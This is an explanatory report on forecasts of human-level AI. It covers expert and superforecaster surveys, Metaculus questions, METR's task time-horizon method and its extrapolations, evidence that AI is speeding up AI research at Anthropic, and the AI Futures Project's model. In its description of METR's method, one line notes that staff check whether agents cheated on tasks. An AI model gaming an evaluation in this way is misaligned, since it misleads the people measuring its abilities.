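The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which consists of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments) and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this will happen if it does.

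The institute defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Unlike HLMI, this definition excludes manual work and refers to a single system.

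In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 is a conditional median, so it doesn't mean that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050. The 50% applies only to the futures in which the panel agrees before 2100, and those make up 80% of the total:

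$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to rise to 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That happens between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if the probability rises evenly. By the same method, the overall chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. For superforecasters, it is 40% by 2047.

This calculation is only an illustration, because multiplying the medians of two sets of answers doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. Imagine a panel of three people:

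- Ana gives a 95% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that this happens by 2050. Her overall chance by 2050 is 47.5%.
- Ben gives 80% and 90%, which makes 72%.
- Carla gives 50% and 30%, which makes 15%.

The medians of their two answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of their overall chances is Ana's 47.5%. To get the correct figure for the real panel, the institute would have to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median.

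The wording of the first question also matters, because it is about what the panel will agree on. In *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter complained that the institute had presented an earlier result as an ordinary probability, when the panellists had been predicting how other panellists would later describe the state of AI. The institute corrected its wording. Some scholars already say that AGI exists and others strongly disagree, so a panel judging the AGI question might take years to reach a majority even after a system had met the definition.

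The remaining 20% covers the chance that AGI arrives after 2100, the chance that it never arrives, and the chance that it exists but most of the panel won't admit it. It therefore doesn't measure how many experts think AGI is impossible. Someone who expected AGI in 2110 and someone who thought it impossible could both give a 0% chance of AGI by 2100.

In the same survey, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. So the typical expert expects about twenty years between a model that can reliably do a day's programming and one that can outperform top professionals in every office job.

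### How many people answer "never"

Most surveys make it difficult to answer "never". In AI Impacts' fixed-years version, a respondent who thinks hard AI is impossible can answer 0% for all three dates. But the gamma curve fitted to the answers always rises to 100% eventually, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this misrepresents people who think HLMI may never arrive.

The effect can be large. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance in 10 years, 10% in 20 and 20% in 40, and privately thinks that if it hasn't happened by then it never will. The best-fitting gamma curve reaches 50% after about 120 years, so the analysis would record that as the person's 50% date, although they don't think the chance will ever reach 50%.

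Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never". Of their 170 respondents, only 7 (4%) did so when asked for the year with a 50% chance, and 28 (16%) did so for the year with a 90% chance. Many of the 28 had given a year for 50%, so they were expressing doubt rather than certainty. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, which made respondents look slightly more confident than they were.

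Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, got a much higher figure in 2016. He wrote to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 80 replied. A quarter of them said "never", and another 67.5% said more than 25 years. But Etzioni asked about superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Someone could expect machines to match people and still doubt that they will ever far surpass them. His respondents were also senior researchers whom the association had honoured for their work, whereas Müller and Bostrom's included many AGI enthusiasts.

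The technology news site Cybernews ran the most recent poll to include the option that AGI can't be built, questioning 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Only four people (3.9%) thought nobody could build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll. About two-thirds said that AGI already exists (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or within three to five (19.4%).

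A poll this small can't give precise percentages, and its definition of AGI is much easier to meet than the definition of HLMI. Still, very few researchers in any of these surveys rule out human-level AI, and far more expect it to take a long time.

### Whether current methods are enough

A forecast date doesn't show how the respondent expects the goal to be reached. For a report in March 2025, a panel set up by the AAAI's president surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, about the future of AI research, and 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

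The question behind this figure was about a method, not a date, though sceptics often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect someone to find a better approach next year. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. Models that reason at length before they answer appeared only in late 2024, and people might disagree about whether they continue the old method or are a new one.

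In response to a similar question in the October 2026 poll, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said that current methods might be enough and 19.4% said that they are enough. This is weak evidence that researchers have become much more confident in current methods since the AAAI survey, because the questions were different and the poll's sample was less than a quarter of the size.

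The answers also show how loosely people use these terms. Going by the percentages, 23 people said that AGI already exists, but only 20 said that current methods are enough to build it, so at least three must believe that AGI exists without being sure that current methods can produce it.

### Forecasting websites and AI companies

Anyone can enter a prediction on the forecasting website Metaculus and change it at any time. The site has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on language and school mathematics tests, and learn an old video game. The harder one includes a more demanding Turing test and the robotic assembly of a model car. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the easier question, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder one, from about 1,900.

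According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates on questions of this kind have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or around 2030. That date lies between the two July medians, so most of the change seems to have happened before 2025. Forecasters were already expecting rapid progress, and the results of early 2026 may have matched their expectations.

The forecast date for the harder Metaculus question is ten years earlier than AI Impacts' date for HLMI, but the question's criteria are much easier to meet than HLMI's. A machine could pass a set of exams and build a model car without being able to run a hotel. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, so people who follow AI closely are probably overrepresented.

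People at AI companies expect the fastest progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared staff at Anthropic with a sample of US adults. 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

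Anthropic's staff may know more, since they use models before the public does and can see how quickly their own work is changing. They also have reasons to be optimistic, including shares in the company and colleagues who mostly agree with them. Much of their work is programming, which AI already does unusually well, so even if they are right about their own jobs, they could be wrong about everyone else's. According to the Portfolio article, the median expert on the LEAP panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

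None of these people had to explain how they arrived at their dates. Other forecasters build models from measured trends in computing power and AI performance, and these models can produce quite different dates.

### The answers side by side

Unless the table states otherwise, a year in the last column is the one by which respondents put the chance at 50%.

| Question | Respondents | Asked | Answer |
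|---|---|---|---|
| When will machines do most jobs as well as a typical person? | Müller and Bostrom: 170 people, many from AGI conferences | 2012–13 | 2040–2050; 4% ticked "never" |
| When will HLMI be feasible? | AI Impacts: 352 responses | 2016 | 2061 |
| When will superintelligence arrive? | Etzioni: 80 AAAI fellows | 2016 | 67.5% said more than 25 years; 25% said "never" |
| When will machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid person? | Zhang and colleagues: 289 researchers | 2019 | 2060 |
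| When will HLMI be feasible? | AI Impacts: 738 researchers in the whole survey | 2022 | 2060 |
| When will HLMI be feasible? | AI Impacts: 1,714 researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| When could machines do every occupation? | AI Impacts: a random subset of 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| When will HLMI be feasible? | AI Impacts: 1,580 researchers in the whole survey | December 2024 | 2042 |
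| When could machines do every occupation? | AI Impacts: 1,580 researchers in the whole survey | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | AAAI panel: 475 people | Published March 2025 | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | Forecasting Research Institute: AI experts | April–May 2026 | 80% chance; conditional median 2050 |
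| The same question | Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 80% chance; conditional median 2047 |
| When will a "weakly general" AI exist? | Metaculus: about 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| When will the first general AI exist? | Metaculus: about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| When will AGI exist? | Cybernews: 103 researchers | October 2026 | 22.3% said it already exists; 3.9% said nobody can build it |
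| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | Sacher and colleagues: US adults and Anthropic staff | Published October 2026 | 39% of adults and 91% of staff said yes |

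## What dates follow from measured trends?

Forecasters can calculate a date instead of asking people for one. They choose something measurable, such as the speed of computers or the difficulty of the tasks that AI completes, work out how fast it has been growing, and project when it will reach a level that counts as hard AI. The growth rate comes from data, but the choice of level and the belief that the growth will continue are still matters of opinion.

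### Computing power

The oldest forecasts of this kind compare computers with the brain. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because programmers had already written software that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

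The hardware arrived roughly when predicted. A $1,600 graphics card from 2022 can do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, but it can't do anything intelligent without a trained model. So in 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. Her estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, the number a brain performs while a person grows up, to about 10⁴¹, the number performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She weighted the estimates, projected when somebody could afford that much computing, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to 2040.

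The main weakness of this method is how widely her estimates range. Even if the computation used in training grew fourfold every year, it would take 28 years to rise from the lowest estimate to the highest.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most recent forecasts start from what AI systems can do. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures this with the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

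1. METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds. One of the longest is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, which took experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, according to Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*.
2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
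3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Staff check whether it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, then reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2.

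Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Fitting the curve to those two horizons gives a *b* of about 0.58. On that curve, the model has a 72% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The curve also implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that is too far outside the data to be reliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

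A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person five hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success on a particular five-hour task may be well above or below even. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people in step 2 start each task with no background knowledge of the project. Someone who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so METR compares its times with those of a new employee or a freelancer.

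### From four minutes to 16 hours

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Most of these figures come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the one for o3 comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR has since added tasks and corrected an error in its analysis, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months.

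The last two rows are the least certain. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the 50% point, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to Lee, David Rein of METR stressed that the estimate was very noisy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

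METR published a new set of evaluations on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

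### How fast is the horizon doubling?

The original paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. METR's January 2026 figures gave 89 days for the period since 2024. *METR time horizons*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 110 days. Newsroom America uses a doubling time of four months.

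These estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods, and one model's noisy result can change an estimate more when the period is short. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. Her forecast allowed for the possibility that growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had reached half that figure, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

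The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to its better programmers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the doubling time too.

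### Working out a date

If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the time it takes to grow from *h* to some longer task *T* is

$$D \times \log_2\left(\frac{T}{h}\right)$$

The calculation starts from 16 hours in March 2026. A working month of about 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about 7 doublings, which take 28 months at four months per doubling. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation for 80% reliability, starting from the four hours that the technology writer Ramez Naam gives for Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

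| Task | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | January 2027 | Spring 2027 | March 2028 |
| One year, 50% success | November 2027 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| One month, 80% success | July 2027 | End of 2027 | May 2029 |
| One year, 80% success | May 2028 | March 2029 | June 2031 |

The dates in the table depend most on the doubling time. Changing it from four months to seven delays the year-long task by almost two years, while a starting horizon that was wrong by a factor of 2.3 would move the dates by only about five months if the doubling time were four months. Small changes in the doubling time also add up. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings would take 21 months instead of 28. If each took 10% longer, they would take 38 months.

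To treat any of these dates as the arrival of hard AI, one has to assume that:

- **The trend continues.** It has held since 2019, but only for tasks of up to about 16 hours. The year-long task is 125 times longer than anything METR could measure reliably in the spring.
- **Every doubling is the same amount of progress.** *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has even steps, as a thermometer does. Going from one minute to two may be much easier than going from one year to two, or much harder.
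- **Half is good enough.** In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate says little about reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate. If so, a stricter standard delays the date without changing the trend.
- **Other work follows software.** METR found similar growth in areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. Work that lagged a thousandfold behind software would be ten doublings behind, which is more than three years at the four-month rate and almost six at the seven-month rate.
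- **Longer tasks of the same kind amount to hard AI.**

The last assumption is the most doubtful. METR chose tasks that have clear instructions and that a computer can mark, and most jobs aren't like that. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also points out that the tests involve no other people and that mistakes in them rarely have lasting consequences. METR agrees with much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* concludes that the original study provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

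A year-long task also differs in kind from a year's worth of short ones. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. Someone who spends a year on one project has to remember what failed in March and decide in June whether to start again. A system that could do that in software would have overcome some of the failures agents show in open-ended work. It might still be unable to do it in a hospital or a school, so success in software alone would not make it hard AI in the range sense.

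### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The dates in the table are calculated from a constant doubling time. If AI helps to build its successors, the time between models could shrink, and those dates would be too late.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's internal index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

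On a simple reading, AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, or 0.72. Without AI, the pace would then have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be multiplying Anthropic's rate of progress by about 1.6. In informal polls, employees estimated a much larger effect on their own work, averaging 12 times. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but the two figures are compatible. If half the work of improving a model became 12 times faster and the other half took as long as before, the whole process would be only 1.8 times as fast.

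Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR says the true increase could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

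The acceleration may have other explanations. Naam points out that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of this period. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

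A separate METR experiment in July found much smaller effects. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took them about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. Six AI models then tried to improve on an already fast version, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. The experiment did not include the unreleased models that Anthropic's staff were using by the autumn, and a model may be more useful to a researcher as an expert assistant than as an agent working alone.

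Speeding up research also doesn't guarantee that it will keep getting faster. If AI doubled the pace of research once and had no further effect, progress would simply continue at twice the old rate. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. In September 2026 Cunningham and others argued that this feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's finding two months later doesn't refute them, since most of the AI contribution at Anthropic still came from helping human researchers. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

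### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the scenario AI 2027, tries to include this feedback in its calculations. Its model first estimates, mostly from trends in time horizons and computing power, when AI will become an automated coder, able to do all the programming at an AI company. From then on, faster programming speeds up experiments, which leads to better models.

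Research at that stage still needs people to judge which experiments are worth running, an ability AI researchers call research taste. The model's next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which has this ability too and can take over all AI research. After that comes what the group calls top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. This is close to hard AI in the range sense, although it leaves out physical jobs.

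In December 2025 the model's central dates were May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The Japanese commentary *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) explains that this version took more account of limits on electricity, data centres and chips.

By November 2026 the group had moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Eli Lifland, a member of the group, whose median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. All of the group's forecasters expected it at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These are the forecasters' own judgements, based on several ways of extrapolating the data.

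They named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest influence, so much of the change depends on evidence the public can't see. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report surprised him less, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying similar things. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

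### Could the trend slow down?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One reason to expect this is that companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct answers, as quickly as they once could. It used to take up only a small part of the computing budget. A company that raised its share from 1% to 50% could do fifty times as much without spending more overall, but after that the share could at most double. *METR time horizons* predicted in February that growth would return to a slower pace for this reason in 2026 or 2027.

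The AI Futures forecasters had expected benchmark trends to slow, if anything, but so far the trends have accelerated. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had given progress this fast about a 4% chance. This counts against predictions of a slowdown in 2026, but Ord's forecast is about 2027 and later.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Naam objects that the time horizon measures the wrong thing. In September and November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its models succeed at tasks of different lengths in the company's own research, and Google released a similar chart. Naam calculates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

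Some of this gap was expected. METR's human times come from people new to the project, and Naam says METR estimated that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. AI 2027 had also warned that real tasks might be very different from benchmark tasks. If both horizons grew at the same rate, even a 33-fold gap would be only about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate.

But Naam says they are not growing at the same rate. In his analysis, the horizon for OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening. Five months at one company is a short record, and people may give a better model harder and vaguer tasks, which would hide some of its improvement. Even at METR's rates, though, starting from 16 minutes in October 2026 makes a large difference. A year-long task at 80% reliability would be about 13 doublings away,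 or early 2031 at four months per doubling and spring 2034 at seven.

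## Why do the estimates differ so much, and how have earlier ones fared?

METR and Naam both extrapolate from the length of tasks that AI completes, but their dates are years apart because they start from different kinds of work. Similarly, forecasters of hard AI often disagree because they use one word for two different events. Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main forecasting methods for RAND in early 2026 and concluded that definitions explain some of the disagreement. They add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different dates.

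Nobody has measured exactly how much each cause contributes to the spread, but the surveys give a rough idea. Asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" moved AI Impacts' latest estimate by 56 years. Changing who answers has much less effect, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters were only three years apart on the same question. The typical expert's own range of dates was much wider than that three-year gap.

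*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first paper on its 339 experts, puts a figure on this. Disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty account for about half of the variance each. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it adds up neatly:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each person's forecast} + \text{variance between people's central dates}$$

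Suppose one expert's central date is 2035 and another's is 2055, each with a standard deviation of ten years. Each forecast has a variance of 10², or 100. Combining the two forecasts adds another 100, because each central date is ten years from the midpoint, 2045. The total variance is 200, a standard deviation of about 14 years. If the two experts agreed on 2045 but remained as unsure as before, the standard deviation would fall only to ten years.

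Even a careful review can mix up definitions. AI Impacts asked about machines that can do every task, but in one passage Sarma and colleagues describe its question in Müller and Bostrom's terms, as being about machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier.

### Are language models the wrong route?

The biggest disagreement about the technology is whether today's methods are enough. People who think they are often point to scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its developers use more computation and data. In a simple form,

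$$L = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *C* is the computation used in training, and *a* and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the error by 11%. This kind of regularity has held over several powers of ten.

The formula doesn't predict what a model with a lower error will be able to do. Some new abilities may also seem sudden only because of how researchers score the answers. If they count only perfect answers, steady improvement on each step of a long task can look like a breakthrough, and a forecaster who sees only the final score could easily misjudge the trend.

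LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of how the world works, have no grounding in the senses and can't plan. He instead proposes a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which learns by observation and predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next. When a ball rolls off a table, such a system should predict that the ball will fall, without predicting every thread of the carpet it lands on.

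Chollet complains that language models rely too much on patterns from training and adapt too little to the task at hand. According to the newsletter article *AGI Forecasting*, he has claimed that the focus on scaling them may have "set back progress to AGI by five to ten years". ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test the ability to adapt. Several models now score above 96% on it, so nobody can reasonably claim that systems built on language models cannot adapt to a new game. Chollet could fairly reply that these models reason at length while they play, so they are not simply bigger versions of the ones he criticised. Part of the dispute would then be about whether they still count as the same approach.

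The supply of text is a more practical worry. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. They can generate new material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but it is less clear what would replace human writing in other subjects.

Sarma and colleagues link these views to dates. People who expect scaling to be enough tend to say the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think a few targeted innovations are missing tend to say the mid-2030s or 2040s, and those who think a new approach is needed tend to say the 2050s or later. LeCun doesn't fit this pattern, because he rejects scaling but expects someone to find a better method fairly soon. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though it could take much longer. A decade from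 then is 2034, eight years before the date in AI Impacts' latest survey.

### Will AI speed up its own development?

If language models can do AI research, they might discover the approach that replaces them. LeCun could then be right that hard AI needs a different approach, and it could still arrive within a few years, as some people expect. Some sceptics also deny that language models could discover that approach. They think the missing ideas require a conceptual leap that current systems can't make, so people would have to find them.

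Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, so people should see the change coming. His gradual scenario would still feel very fast. It requires only that world output doubles over four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles in one. Others think AI could compress years of progress into months inside a laboratory, before outsiders notice. A third group expects shortages of chips, data or new theory to hold progress back even if AI does all the research.

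An invented example shows how much the estimates depend on whether AI speeds up research by a growing amount. Nadia and Tom agree that AI already makes research about 1.6 times as fast, which is one reading of METR's findings at Anthropic. They also agree that the work left before hard AI would take human researchers 20 years without AI. Tom thinks the speed-up will stay at 1.6, because experiments need chips and time however clever the researcher is. Nadia thinks the speed-up will double every two years.

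Tom divides 20 by 1.6 and gets 12.5 years, which he counts from January 2027 to reach mid-2039. Nadia expects researchers to complete 3.2 years' worth of work over 2027 and 2028 and another 6.4 over the next two years, which leaves 10.4. From 2031 she expects them to complete 6.4 years' worth every year, so they finish in August 2032.

| Work remaining, in years of research without AI | Tom: speed-up stays at 1.6 | Nadia: speed-up doubles every two years |
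|---|---|---|
| 20 | Mid-2039 | August 2032 |
| 100 | Mid-2089 | January 2037 |

The second row shows the dates if language models are a dead end and five times as much work remains. This delays Tom's date by 50 years but Nadia's by less than five, so the argument about the right route affects Tom's forecast far more than Nadia's.

Accepting Nadia's later date requires a lot of confidence in her premise, since research would have to run more than 25 times as fast by 2035. The evidence for any speed-up comes mostly from one company and covers about a year. Sarma and colleagues also warn that companies may need more automation just to maintain their old pace.

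### A machine that can do the work and an economy that uses it

Computer scientists usually try to predict when the first system with a given ability will appear, while economists predict when it will affect jobs and output. Sarma and colleagues observe that someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right. American factories didn't show large productivity gains until two to four decades after they began to adopt electricity, partly because owners had to reorganise the factories around it.

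Software spreads much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of release, and a sufficiently capable AI could help firms install it and redesign their work. But reorganising a hospital is much harder than opening an account. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

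Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that forecasters disagree less about the technology than about how history works. One of their examples is the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from it. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil more carefully accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but expects a new one to continue the overall curve. Someone who doubts that a successor will always appear can expect a plateau from the same graph.

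Fisher and Severini are right that no amount of data about today's models can settle whether such a curve will continue, but they probably underrate the technical evidence. A single METR report helped move some of the AI Futures forecasters' dates by about three years, and their view of history presumably didn't change.

### Who gains from an early date?

AI companies benefit when people believe that hard AI is close, because the belief attracts investors and staff. They have also backed it with their own money. The largest technology firms planned to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, whereas Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom, received about $500 million over a decade. This spending adds little independent evidence for an early date, because the firms that spend the most also make many of the boldest forecasts, and a firm with doubts might still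 spend heavily for fear that a rival will build hard AI first.

A forecast can also help make itself true. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling became a target for the industry, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If investors believe AGI will arrive by 2030, they may supply the money that helps it arrive sooner.

Sceptics have interests too. Marcus has a public bet on slow progress, and LeCun left Meta to found a company working on his alternative to language models. Fisher and Severini describe how the two sides accuse each other. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, says that some of the executives who warn about AI want regulation that would protect them from competitors. Any of these people may still be right, and most probably believe what they say. Their reasons deserve more attention than their motives,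 particularly when they state in advance what would change their minds.

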